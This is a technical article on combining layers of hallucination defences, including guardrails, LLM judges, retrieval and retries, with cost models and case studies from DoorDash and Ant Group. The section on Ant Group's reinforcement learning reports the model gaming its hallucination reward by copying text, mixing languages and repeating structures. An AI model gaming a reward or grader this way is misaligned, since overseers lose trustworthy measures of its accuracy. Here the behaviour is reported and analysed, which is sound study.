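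The test used uncorrected rules, and the researchers had made its wrong answers by altering right ones. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy with 62 test answers, several hours spent correcting the rules raised the share of valid answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to zero. People had to settle questions that the text left open, such as whether passengers who take a badly delayed flight can still claim a refund. The software had also turned "no refund if the flight operated" into a rule without the exceptions that appear later in the document.

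Language models translate the text into logic, and the mathematical guarantee applies only after that step. The guarantee also covers only what the variables describe. AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim a late homework deadline. The system may find the claim valid if no variable records whether the note is real.

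### When checking is easier than writing

One unreliable model can still usefully check another, because checking is often easier than writing. The writer has to choose every claim in an answer and get them all right, while the checker only has to decide whether one claim at a time matches the evidence beside it. Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in classifying statements, which also suggests that checking is easier. In practice, GPT-4 recognised most of its own false justifications when it saw them one at a time.

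The advantage shrinks when checking requires the same reasoning as writing. To verify that $35.40 isn't enough for the park, a checker has to consider every way of paying. Claims that something doesn't exist are also hard to check, because confirming "no exceptions apply" may require reading the entire policy, even though one passage can refute it. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy was 82.7% when it compared answers with a source, but 77.1% when it looked for contradictions within a text.

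A checker that uses the same model or documents as the writer also shares its mistakes, such as the 60 days on the outdated refund page. Biswas and Vernier acknowledge that their judge treats the source as correct. Wang and colleagues kept language models out of their live detector partly because earlier research found that they tend to accept their own output as correct. AI agents that review their own work have the same problem.

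Shared mistakes can greatly reduce the number of errors a checker catches. Suppose 30% of the shop's bad drafts repeat an outdated page that the checker also reads. The checker catches none of these and 80% of the others, so its overall recall is 0.7 × 80% = 56%. If 50 out of 1,000 drafts are bad, 22 errors reach customers, compared with 10 if the checker caught 80% of all bad drafts. A second checker that reads the same page wouldn't help, but comparing the refund period with the shop's order database would.

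### Delay, retries and human review

Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. A guardrail that needs the complete draft makes the customer wait for both the writing and the check. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks works this way and adds 5 to 15 seconds on average. The span detector that Rathmayr and colleagues tested took 81 milliseconds, which a customer wouldn't notice. A shop can use a fast detector on every answer and reserve slower ones for answers that promise money.

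Retries add more delay and can give invented answers more chances to pass the guardrail. Suppose the pages don't contain an answer and the model invents one every time. If the detector has 80% recall and its errors are independent, the chance that an invented answer gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

An and colleagues tested retries by giving a model each checker's feedback and letting it revise an answer up to ten times. A single LLM judge accepted 42.0% of the answers at first and 99.8% at the end, including an answer to each of the 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer. Automated Reasoning checks accepted an answer to only one of those questions, but their overall approval rate rose only from 10.5% to 23.6%. Feedback worked better with corrected policies from six businesses, where three rounds raised approvals from 9% to 46%. A shop should allow one or two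 retries before escalating, and shouldn't retry if the search found no relevant page.

Escalation requires people to review the blocked drafts. With the detector from the base-rate example, the guardrail blocks 875 of 10,000 drafts a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes about 44 hours a day, more than half of it spent on sound drafts. Sending people only the cases where the judge's confidence is low saves time but misses many errors. GPT-6 Sol's confidence was at least 90% in 88% of its decisions, and these included 69% of its mistakes.

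Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Wang and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed, the annotators were wrong in 11, and in 10 of those they had missed a hallucination. The two people who checked the RAGLens revisions agreed with each other 78.3% of the time. Reviewers who see only blocked drafts can't find the errors the detector missed, so the shop also needs them to check a random sample of the answers it showed. If 1.1% of those answers are bad, a sample of 300 will contain about three bad answers, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

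## How the effects of several layers combine

A shop that has measured each layer on its own may want to work out how many errors will remain when all of them run together. It can multiply if the layers fail independently, which means that the errors one layer misses are no harder than average for the next. With *e* for the starting error rate and *r*₁ to *rₙ* for the share of errors that each layer removes,

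remaining rate = *e* × (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *rₙ*)

Suppose 20% of answers contain an error at first, and three layers each remove 70% of the errors that reach them. The remaining rate is 20% × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54%. Per 100 answers, the first layer removes 14 errors, the second 4.2 and the third about 1.3, although all three are equally effective.

The delay and the wrongly blocked answers that each layer adds don't shrink in the same way. If each layer is a check that takes a second and wrongly blocks 3% of the sound answers it receives, the third check adds another second and blocks almost as many sound answers as the first. Together, the three checks block 8.7% of sound answers.

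### Errors that escape every layer

Some errors have a cause that defeats every layer. If these make up a share *c* of the original errors, and *r*₁ to *rₙ* now apply only to the others, the formula becomes

remaining rate = *e* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*₁) × … × (1 − *rₙ*)]

If a tenth of the errors get past every layer, three layers leave an error rate of about 2.5%, with 2% from those errors and 0.49% from the rest. That is more than four times the 0.54% that independent layers would leave. A fourth layer of the same quality would cut the 0.54% to 0.16%, but it cuts the 2.5% only to 2.1%, and no number of further layers can bring the rate below 2%.

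An outdated source is one such cause. If the shop's old 60-day refund page is still online, every layer can work as intended and the customer still gets the wrong answer.

A false premise in a question can get through in a similar way. If the model gives the correct returns address without correcting the premise, a guardrail that checks only the claims in the answer will not detect the error. Layers can also fail together when the checker is built on the same model that wrote the answer.

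Layers can also overlap partially. If two checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If two checks each miss 30% of errors, together they miss 9% when the correlation ρ between their misses is zero and 19.5% when ρ is 0.5. At 0.5, the second check catches only 35% of the errors the first one missed, although it catches 70% of all errors when tested alone.

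A checker from a different supplier may share fewer of the writing model's errors, but will probably still share some. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agreed on a wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for models that were individually accurate. A company that pairs the best available writing model with the best available checker may therefore get less protection from the checker than it expects.

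*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures exaggerate the overlap because the study defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0 and is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

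Different kinds of checker can share errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of the decision model Jev, so passing cases from one judge to the other gained little. That study was about grading against rubrics, and disagreement among the human raters may explain some of the apparent errors. On RAGTruth, however, Liu and colleagues gained about two points of balanced accuracy from a similar chain.

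*Skills That Don't Exist* shows that different models can invent the same names. The study tested a filter that kept the name of a recommended add-on skill only if at least two of 12 set-ups had produced it. This removed 92.8% of invented names, but also 55.2% of real ones. The remaining 7.2% of invented names were recommended more often than the rest, and made up 15.3% of all invented recommendations. Some of this agreement arose because three of the 12 set-ups ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, in different software. But in a related test, six models separately invented the name "classification-model-builder".

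### Browsing and a better model

Testing the multiplication rule requires results for two layers, each with and without the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides them for a better base model and web browsing, a form of retrieval. It gives claim-level error rates for the reasoning model o3 and its successor, gpt-5-thinking. The questions come from LongFact, a set of prompts for detailed answers about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and from FActScore, a set of prompts for biographies.

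On FActScore, OpenAI measured an error rate of 24.2% for o3 without browsing and 5.7% with it, a reduction of about 76%. The same relative reduction would lower gpt-5-thinking's rate from 3.7% to 0.9%. OpenAI measured 1.0% for that model with browsing.

| Test | o3 | o3 with browsing | gpt-5-thinking | With browsing, expected | With browsing, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
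| LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

Multiplying the layers' effects works well here, and it also explains why browsing removes fewer errors per 100 claims from the better model's answers. On FActScore, browsing removed 18.5 errors per 100 claims from o3's answers and 2.7 from gpt-5-thinking's. On LongFact's concept questions, it removed 1.4 from o3's and 0.4 from gpt-5-thinking's.

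The smaller models fit the multiplication rule less well. On FActScore, browsing cut o4-mini's rate from 37.7% to 5.1%. The same proportional cut would have lowered the rate of its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, from 3.7% to 0.5%, but its measured rate with browsing was 1.0%. On the concept questions, browsing raised o4-mini's rate from 2.3% to 3.1% but lowered its successor's from 0.9% to 0.6%. Multiplication can give a company a first estimate, but the company would need to test the two layers together before relying on it.

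The grading may also make models with browsing look more accurate than they are. OpenAI used o3 to list the claims in each answer and check them on the web. If a model copies an error from a web page and o3 checks the claim against the same page, o3 won't count the error. A model without browsing has fewer chances to benefit from this.

The choice of o3 as the baseline also matters. Without browsing, the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in steps, had an error rate of 1.1% on LongFact's object questions, lower than gpt-5-thinking's 1.4%. A *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* notes this and describes a test of literature citations in which GPT-5, without internet access, got 39% wrong. A model can therefore have a low average error rate on broad questions but a high one on a particular kind of claim.

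Error rates were higher on prompts like those of real ChatGPT users. OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of the claims gpt-5-thinking made with browsing, and in 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 22.0% of o3's. The card has no results for these prompts without browsing, so these figures can't be used to test the rule.

These data are now out of date, since OpenAI has released several newer generations of models. By December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five domains, including law and finance. Such low rates make it hard to measure the effect of adding another layer. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, GPT-5 Thinking with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a benchmark in which an estimated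 3% of the entries are faulty. Researchers have since built harder tests, such as *HalluHard*, which uses multi-turn conversations.

### Self-checking after retrieval

*Skills That Don't Exist* tested retrieval and self-checking separately and together on 2,000 prompts. With retrieval, the model received the names of the ten most similar real skills and was told to recommend only those. With self-checking, the model reviewed its list and removed any name it couldn't verify. The table shows averages across four open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

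| Layers | Names that were invented | Prompts with no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 73.9% |
| Self-checking | 33.2% | 87.4% |
| Retrieval | 3.2% | 68.0% |
| Retrieval and self-checking | 2.7% | 79.4% |

Adding self-checking after retrieval reduced the share of invented names by only half a point, while the share of empty answers rose from 68.0% to 79.4%. The share of prompts that received a recommendation therefore fell from 32.0% to 20.6%, a drop of more than a third. If each non-empty answer contained one name, self-checking would have discarded more than 20 real names for every invented one. Some of the empty answers were appropriate, because many of the forum questions among the prompts had no matching skill.

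Multiplying the separate effects predicts the combined rate almost exactly. Self-checking alone left 81% of the original rate, and 81% of 3.2% is 2.6%. But the match is partly luck, because the results for individual models differ widely. For Ministral-3 8B, self-checking alone raised the rate from 61.3% to 65.0%, but self-checking after retrieval cut it from 1.6% to 0.4%. For Granite 3.3 8B, self-checking after retrieval lowered the rate only slightly, from 10.0% to 9.8%.

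Self-checking failed because the models couldn't recognise real names. In a separate yes-or-no test, seven models rejected about 91% of the names they had invented, but also 90% of the real ones. Their balanced accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, and 53% when they judged names that other models had invented.

With retrieval, Qwen 3.5 9B invented hardly any skill names, but it also named the correct skill less often. Among prompts with a known correct skill, retrieval lowered the share for which Qwen named that skill from 16.5% to 10.0%, while it raised Ministral's share from 1.7% to 12.9%. The value of a retriever also depended on the model in the Luxembourg law tests.

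A model can decline more questions and make far fewer errors while still giving almost as many right answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA without web access. Out of 100 questions, o4-mini declined 1, got 24 right and 75 wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52, got 22 right and 26 wrong. Training a model to verify its own facts may also work better than asking it to review a finished list. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that such training reduced hallucinations mainly by removing wrong answers rather than by declining questions the model could answer.

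### More layers in résumé rewriting

In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) added layers to a system that rewrites résumés to suit a job advertisement. Such a system can invent experience. In one test, it changed a candidate's work with Amazon's cloud tools into work with Microsoft's. The first layer was a set of rules in the prompt, such as a ban on inventing employers or changing qualifications. The table gives the errors that software detected in 25 résumés rewritten by GPT-4.1-nano, a small model.

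| Layers | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Prompt rules | 0 |
| Prompt rules and release dates of technologies | 3 |
| The above and a check for unfamiliar cloud services | 2 |
| The above and a count of bullet points | 4 |
| The above and a second model as reviewer | 3 |

The prompt rules removed every detected error, so the other layers had nothing left to improve. The sample is too small to show that the other layers did harm. Even with no errors detected in 25 résumés, the true share of faulty résumés could still be about 11%. Indukuri and Agrawal consider two of the last three errors to be false alarms, but these involved changes such as "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst", which an employer might see as a false promotion.

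Part of the measurement is circular, because the cloud check uses the same code as the software that counted cloud errors. When the check is on, it restores the original text wherever it finds an error, so the count must be zero. This matters because 55 of the original 62 errors were cloud errors. The circularity doesn't affect the result for the prompt rules alone, because the cloud check was off in that test.

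The detectors also have gaps that affect every row. They check for changed employers and job titles but not for invented achievements, such as a 90% cut in response times, although the study lists these among the errors such systems make. Résumés with "zero detected errors" may therefore still be inaccurate.

Indukuri and Agrawal conclude that the additional layers are needed for weaker models and for settings that make a model's output more random. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, the full set cut detected errors from 134 to 1. But these tests compared the full set only with no layers, so the prompt rules alone might have done equally well. A company would need to test that before paying for the other layers.

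### Commercial retrieval products compared

Companies that buy a finished retrieval product can't switch its layers on and off, but they can compare products by results and cost. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three products in August 2026 on 1,000 short factual questions, asking each question three times. They gave every product the same 1,000 web documents, one for each question. The table shows median delays and also includes GPT-5.4 without documents.

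| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when answering | Delay | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 9.2 s | $0.047 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 12.4 s | $0.0018 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 7.0 s | $0.100 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 28.6% | 55.4% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 3.0 s | $0.0006 |

OpenAI's product also runs on GPT-5.4, so the first and last rows come closest to isolating the effect of retrieval. Per 100 questions, retrieval prevented 53.5 errors and cost an extra $4.64, or about 9 cents per error prevented. It also added about six seconds to each answer. Retrieval from a company's own documents is unlikely to prevent as many errors, because the researchers had collected a document for every question in the test.

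Further improvements cost much more. Per 100 questions, OpenAI's product made 1.1 fewer errors than Gemini's but also gave two fewer right answers. It cost $4.52 more, or about $4 per error avoided. The products run on different models, and the Gemini product used a cheap one, so the $4 figure isn't the cost of any single layer.

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, at 97% to 98%, but they declined between 0.2% and 11.1% of the questions. This difference matters most when the documents lack the answer, as they did for 18 of the questions. In 54 attempts each at these questions, Gemini's product answered 53 times, OpenAI's 12 and CustomGPT.ai's 9. Gemini's product got 33 right using what the model had learned in training. Answering without support from the documents would be riskier for a shop's internal rules, which the model wouldn't have learned, though the study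 didn't test private documents.

Outside those 18 questions, almost every wrong answer came with retrieved material. CustomGPT.ai's product cited sources for 98% of its 64 wrong answers, so a guardrail that only required a citation would have caught about one of them. The product also declined to answer 289 questions that the documents did answer, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned nothing. Declining after an empty search prevents guesses, but in these cases better search would have given more customers an answer.

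All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose. They hid the products' names from the judges and published their logs, and OpenAI's product came first on their main score. That score subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer and counts any answer to the 18 unsupported questions as wrong, even a correct one. With a penalty of 9, CustomGPT.ai's product scores 0.645 and Gemini scores 0.588. If correct answers to those questions counted as correct, Gemini would lead by about 0.70 to 0.67. The researchers' rule makes sense for a company that wants only grounded answers, but it favours their product over Gemini.

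CustomGPT.ai was also at a disadvantage because its platform didn't accept a per-request instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues gave the other two products this instruction. CustomGPT.ai's 11.1% therefore reflects its default behaviour, while the other two rates partly reflect the prompt.

### Deciding whether another layer is worth adding

What matters for a new layer is how many of the current system's errors it removes, which may be far fewer than its published removal rate suggests. The shop can find out in four steps:

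1. Run the current system on a sample of real questions, have people grade the answers, and sort the errors by cause.
2. Consider whether the new layer has any information that could reveal those causes, and whether removing a cause directly would be simpler.
3. Run the same questions with and without the new layer. Count the errors it prevents, the errors it adds and the answers it withholds, and record the extra time and money.
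4. Put a price on each of these and add them up.

With *H* for the harm of a wrong answer and *L* for the cost of withholding an answer and passing the question to staff,

net benefit = *H* × (errors prevented − errors added) − *L* × answers withheld − running cost − cost of delay

Suppose a wrong answer costs the shop $40 and passing a question to staff costs $5. A new guardrail catches half of the errors the current system lets through, wrongly blocks 3% of correct answers and costs 1 cent per answer. The table shows the result for 1,000 answers, excluding the cost of delay.

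| Answers wrong before the guardrail | Errors prevented | Answers withheld | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 53.5 | $722 |
| 2% | 10 | 39.4 | $193 |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 32.4 | −$72 |

The guardrail is worth adding only if more than about 0.9% of answers are wrong without it. That threshold would be much lower for a medical service that values the harm of an error at thousands of dollars, and higher for a shop that loses customers whenever a reply takes too long. As with any detector, when fewer answers are wrong, a larger share of the answers it blocks are correct.

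Each added layer is also harder to test than the one before. In the example of three independent layers, the first cuts the error rate from 20% to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about 90 graded answers with the layer and 90 without. The second layer needs about 330 of each, and the third about 1,140. Detecting a fall from 3.2% to 2.7%, like the one from self-checking skill names, would take roughly 18,000 of each. Using the same questions for both groups usually reduces these numbers, because only the answers that change carry information about the difference.

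After adding a layer, the shop should also switch off each older layer in turn, since the new one may have made it redundant. It might find that an LLM judge now prevents one error a month while delaying every reply by two seconds.

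## Complete systems in customer support and insurance

Few companies publish tests in which they switch off one layer at a time. DoorDash, Ant Group and ByteDance have described working systems in detail, but much of their evidence measures the combined effect of several changes or relies on a score that the system was also trained to improve.

### A courier's question at DoorDash

The older automated support system at DoorDash, an American delivery company, led couriers along fixed paths and could quickly resolve only a small share of their problems. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that answers from the company's help articles instead.

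Suppose a courier writes that a restaurant is closed, adds that the customer isn't picking up the phone, and asks whether she will still be paid. The system takes these steps:

1. A model condenses the conversation into a summary of the problem.
2. Software searches past cases for similar problems that a help article resolved, and puts those articles in the prompt.
3. A model drafts a reply.
4. A cheap check compares the draft with successive segments of the articles. If the draft closely resembles one of them, the courier sees it.
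5. Otherwise, an LLM judge reads the draft, the articles and the conversation. It checks whether the draft is grounded, fits the conversation and complies with company policy.
6. If the draft fails, the system tries again or transfers the courier to a person.

Searching past cases probably helps because a courier's description of a problem is more like other couriers' descriptions than like a help article. But a new kind of problem has no past case to match. Errors in the summary can also carry through to the answer. If the summary mentions the unanswered phone but not the closed restaurant, the search may return the wrong article. The draft can then follow that article faithfully and pass the similarity check. The judge might catch the mistake, since it is given the whole conversation, but drafts that pass the first check never reach it.

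DoorDash chose this order to save money and time, after a more sophisticated guardrail proved too slow and expensive. The judge reviews only the drafts that the similarity check flags, so it can approve sound drafts flagged by mistake but can't catch errors the check missed. For example, a draft that promises full pay where the article promises half would closely resemble the article and might never reach the judge. If the check flags a share *s* of hallucinations and the judge rejects a share *j* of those, their combined recall is *s* × *j*, or 81% if each share is 90%.

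Jia and colleagues say the guardrail cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. If rejecting drafts accounted for the whole 90% cut, the similarity check and the judge would each need a recall of at least 90%. That seems high for a similarity check, given how badly such checks did on realistic errors in Sinha's test. DoorDash's definition of hallucination may explain the result, because the company mainly looked for replies that were unrelated or only partly related to the help articles, which a similarity check detects more easily.

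The account doesn't describe how DoorDash counted hallucinations before and after. If it used the judge, both totals would leave out errors the judge can't detect. DoorDash does have people review random transcripts and compare their findings with its automatic quality scores. It also uses reviews to correct misleading wording in the articles, and it runs a set of tests whenever someone changes a prompt.

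### Replacing raw logs with a "case state"

DoorDash's later chatbot also serves customers, and it can look up details of an order or a refund. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* that these lookups filled the model's input with raw events and logs. The input included the information the model needed, but also a great deal of irrelevant material. The model misread fields and suggested policies that didn't exist.

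The engineers added software that turns the lookup results into a structured summary called the "case state". For a late food order, it might list a 35-minute delay, one missing item and a $6 refund the customer has already received. The model writes its reply from this summary instead of searching through dozens of log entries. The summary can introduce errors. Some early versions left out details the model needed, and others were still too cluttered.

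DoorDash simulated conversations to compare dozens of versions of its chatbot. One model plays a customer whose personality, story and aim come from a past transcript. It pushes back on the chatbot's replies and asks for a human agent if the chatbot keeps failing to help. Test software supplies the order data. An LLM judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the chatbot hallucinated. The engineers compared these verdicts with human labels and revised the judge's prompt until its precision and recall were high enough. The system can run more than 200 conversations in under five minutes, so engineers can test a change within hours instead of days.

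Hallucinations in the simulations fell by 90%. The scenarios came from conversations in which the old system had failed, so they left more room for improvement than ordinary conversations would. Choosing the best of dozens of versions on the same test also favours one that happens to suit that test's scenarios and judge. Warne and colleagues report that the improvement carried over into production, but they don't publish the live figures, which could show whether either effect inflated the result.

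### Why two cuts of 90% don't make 99%

DoorDash's two error reductions can't be multiplied together, because they don't apply to the same kind of error in the same system. Two successive 90% reductions that did would leave 1% of the original hallucinations.

| | Guardrail (2024) | Case state (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Couriers | Customers and couriers |
| Starting point | Presumably the chatbot without the guardrail | A later chatbot that read raw logs |
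| Main errors | Replies that strayed from the help articles | Misread fields and invented policies |
| Where measured | Not stated | Simulations based on past failures |
| Rates before and after | Not published | Not published |

Suppose the guardrail cut the first chatbot's hallucination rate from 10% to 1%. The later chatbot did more and read more data, so its rate might have risen to 8% even with a guardrail. If so, the case state would have cut it to 0.8%, not 0.1%. Without the actual rates, nobody outside DoorDash can tell how often its chatbot hallucinates today.

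*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of test that DoorDash hasn't published, for a support system at a financial platform. The model normally picks an entry from a list of frequently asked questions, asks the customer to clarify, or hands the case to a person, rather than composing its own answer. When it picks an entry, the software takes the reply from that entry, and a model may summarise it. This leaves little room for invented policies, but the model can still pick the wrong entry.

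The researchers tested two improvements separately and together. One was a reranker trained on the company's own questions, and the other was DPO for the model that makes the final choice. They counted a conversation as correct only if every reply in it was acceptable.

| Reranker | Final choice | Correct conversations (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 86.5% |
| Trained | Original | 88.5% |
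| Original | DPO | 90.5% |
| Trained | DPO | 92.5% |

The error rate fell from 13.5% to 7.5%. Multiplying the separate effects predicts 8.1%, and adding them predicts the observed 7.5%, but these predictions differ by about one conversation in 200, too few to show which is right. The separate improvements were only four and eight conversations, and Wu and colleagues claim no statistical significance. They also measured correct decisions rather than hallucinations.

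The trained reranker put the right entry first for 79.2% of questions, up from 69.4%, but this made only 2% more conversations correct. Better ranking helped little because the model is given the top ten entries, and these already included the right one for 96.6% of questions.

Wu and colleagues used just 117 preference pairs for DPO. The better choice was a question instead of a wrong entry in 53 pairs, a different entry in 38, and an entry instead of a needless question in 26. Borovkov and colleagues trained on thousands of raw staff corrections, which made their model worse. Wu and colleagues may have done better because they kept only pairs they were confident about, and because their pairs didn't all push the model towards the same action.

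After launch, reviewers checked 1,508 conversations from each system and judged 89.52% correct for the new system and 79.00% for the platform's older retrieval system. The samples came from different entry points, and the company didn't assign customers at random, so one system may have received easier questions.

### How Ant Group trained an insurance model

DoorDash's layers act on each request, while Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, built much of its protection into the model. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents INS-S1, a family of insurance models whose main versions have 32 billion and 235 billion parameters.

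Many insurance terms are easy to confuse. For example, the "cash value" of a policy is what customers get if they cancel it, while the "sum assured" is what the insurer promises to pay on a claim. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions whose wrong options swap such terms or slightly change a number. They also trained the model to reason in a fixed order and cite the clause it relied on. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the score for analysing what a policy covers from 62.70 to 92.25.

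The training data aimed directly at hallucination has two parts. The first teaches four general skills, mostly with public data from outside insurance.

| Skill | Main training material |
|---|---|
| Refusing when the evidence is missing | Questions about Chinese legal documents |
| Finding the right passage among distractors | A Chinese reading test |
| Summarising without adding anything | News articles |
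| Checking and correcting an answer | A Chinese fact-checking collection |

The second part consists of insurance questions and answers that a model generated from lists of frequently asked questions. Another model checks each pair for consistency. Consistent pairs train INS-S1 to answer, and inconsistent ones train it to refuse. If the checker wrongly rejects a good pair, INS-S1 learns to decline a question it could have answered.

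Zhu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model. The last column of the table is 100 minus the factuality score.

| Training data | Factuality score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.80 | 25.20 |
| General skills | 81.34 | 18.66 |
| Insurance questions | 84.99 | 15.01 |
| Both | 88.42 | 11.58 |

The paper's figure of 18.21% for the full gain is relative to the starting score, and equals 13.62 points. Separately, the general skills add 6.54 points and the insurance questions add 10.19. These sum to 16.73, so about 3 points overlap. Once the model has trained on insurance questions, the general skills add only 3.43 points.

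Most of this overlap would be expected even if the two data sets worked independently. If the shortfall from 100 is treated as an error rate, the multiplication rule for independent layers predicts a shortfall of 11.1 with both data sets, or a score of 88.9. The measured score is half a point lower. That gap may be due to chance, as the paper reports neither the number of test questions nor any repeated training runs. It also doesn't report how often each version refused, so it's unclear whether some of the improvement came with needless refusals.

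### Four rewards and the tricks they taught

After fine-tuning, Ant Group used reinforcement learning, with GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter model. Part of the reward came from the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a small detector from the retrieval software company Vectara. HHEM scores how well a source supports a summary on a scale from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts a score below 0.5 as a hallucination.

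The researchers had to revise the reward three times because the model kept finding ways to game it.

| Version | Addition to the reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalty for unsupported content, based on HHEM | Copy its input word for word |
| 2 | Penalty for too much copied wording | Mix Chinese and English |
| 3 | Penalty for mixing languages | Repeat the same structures |
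| 4 | Penalty for repetitive patterns | No new trick reported |

Copying the source text works because the text always supports itself. Once copying was penalised, the model could switch language mid-sentence, which kept the meaning but reduced the overlap in wording. None of these tricks requires a false statement, so a detector of unsupported claims has nothing to flag. The researchers could penalise the tricks because they are easy to see in the output. A subtle error that HHEM fails to flag is much harder to notice, and none of the listed penalties addresses it.

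Discouraging copying is also risky in insurance, where exact wording can decide a claim. If a policy pays after "24 consecutive hours" in hospital, a model that avoids the original phrase might write "a day in hospital", which a customer could take to include two shorter visits. Software that inserts the original clause verbatim would avoid this. Zhu and colleagues don't report hallucination rates for the separate versions, so the effect of each penalty on hallucination is unknown.

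### What the fall from 2.8% to 0.6% measures

With the final reward, the 32-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 0.6% on Vectara's test, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, the model it started from. Its average score on general tests fell only slightly, from 79.25 to 78.70.

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* from August 2025 gives the same 0.6% for a model called "AntGroup Finix-S1-32B", which is probably INS-S1 under another name. The models had to summarise short documents, and the rates cover the 831 that every model summarised. The fall from 2.8% to 0.6% therefore means about 5 flagged summaries instead of 23. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came second with 0.7%, or about 6.

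HHEM both supplied the reward and graded the test, so the result shows that the model learned to score well on HHEM. It is evidence of fewer real hallucinations only to the extent that HHEM is accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared HHEM's open version with human labels on four data sets. Its balanced accuracy on whole summaries averaged 65.8%, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o with the best prompt. The commercial version may be more accurate. Vectara's leaderboard names that version as the one it uses, but Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, write that the leaderboard uses the open one.

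Suppose Qwen3-32B hallucinated in 60 of the 831 summaries and HHEM detected 23 of them. If training removed 18 of the errors that HHEM can detect and none of the others, HHEM's count would fall by 78%, from 23 to 5, while the true number would fall by 30%, from 60 to 42.

Researchers picked 75 of the leaderboard's articles on which several detectors, including HHEM, often disagreed, and had people label ten models' summaries of each. According to Tamber and colleagues, most annotators found an unwanted hallucination in 396 of the 750 summaries. The open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 52.6%, little better than guessing. HHEM usually does better than this, because these articles were chosen for being difficult, but the result shows that a summary can pass HHEM and still contain a hallucination.

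INS-S1's training data may have given it a further advantage. Some of its summarisation examples came from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which is also the main source of the leaderboard's documents. The model was therefore trained on the same kind of text, and possibly on some of the same articles.

News articles with a median length of about 217 words are also much simpler than insurance contracts. Vectara has since introduced a harder test because the best models' scores had become too similar. The new test has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. In the first results, the best model had a hallucination rate of 3.3%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%. GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 1.4% on the old test. An insurer choosing a model would learn more from the newer test, and even more from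 testing models on its own contracts.

Both tests leave refusals out of the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the hardest documents. Ant Group's model didn't do this on the old test, where it answered 99.8% of the time.

### A blind test on real insurance questions

Ant Group also compared two 235-billion-parameter models in a double-blind test on real queries from its insurance business. One started from INS-S1 and the other from the general model Qwen3, and both had the same kind of final training for the business.

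| Measure | Starting from Qwen3 | Starting from INS-S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 89.58% | 92.47% |
| Professional quality | 83.20% | 87.07% |
| Preferred or tied | 50.39% | 59.27% |
| Average length | 258 | 262 |

If factuality is the share of answers without factual errors, the share with errors fell 28%, from 10.42% to 7.53%. The reduction on HHEM was 79%. About one answer in 13 still had a factual error, whereas HHEM flagged about one summary in 167.

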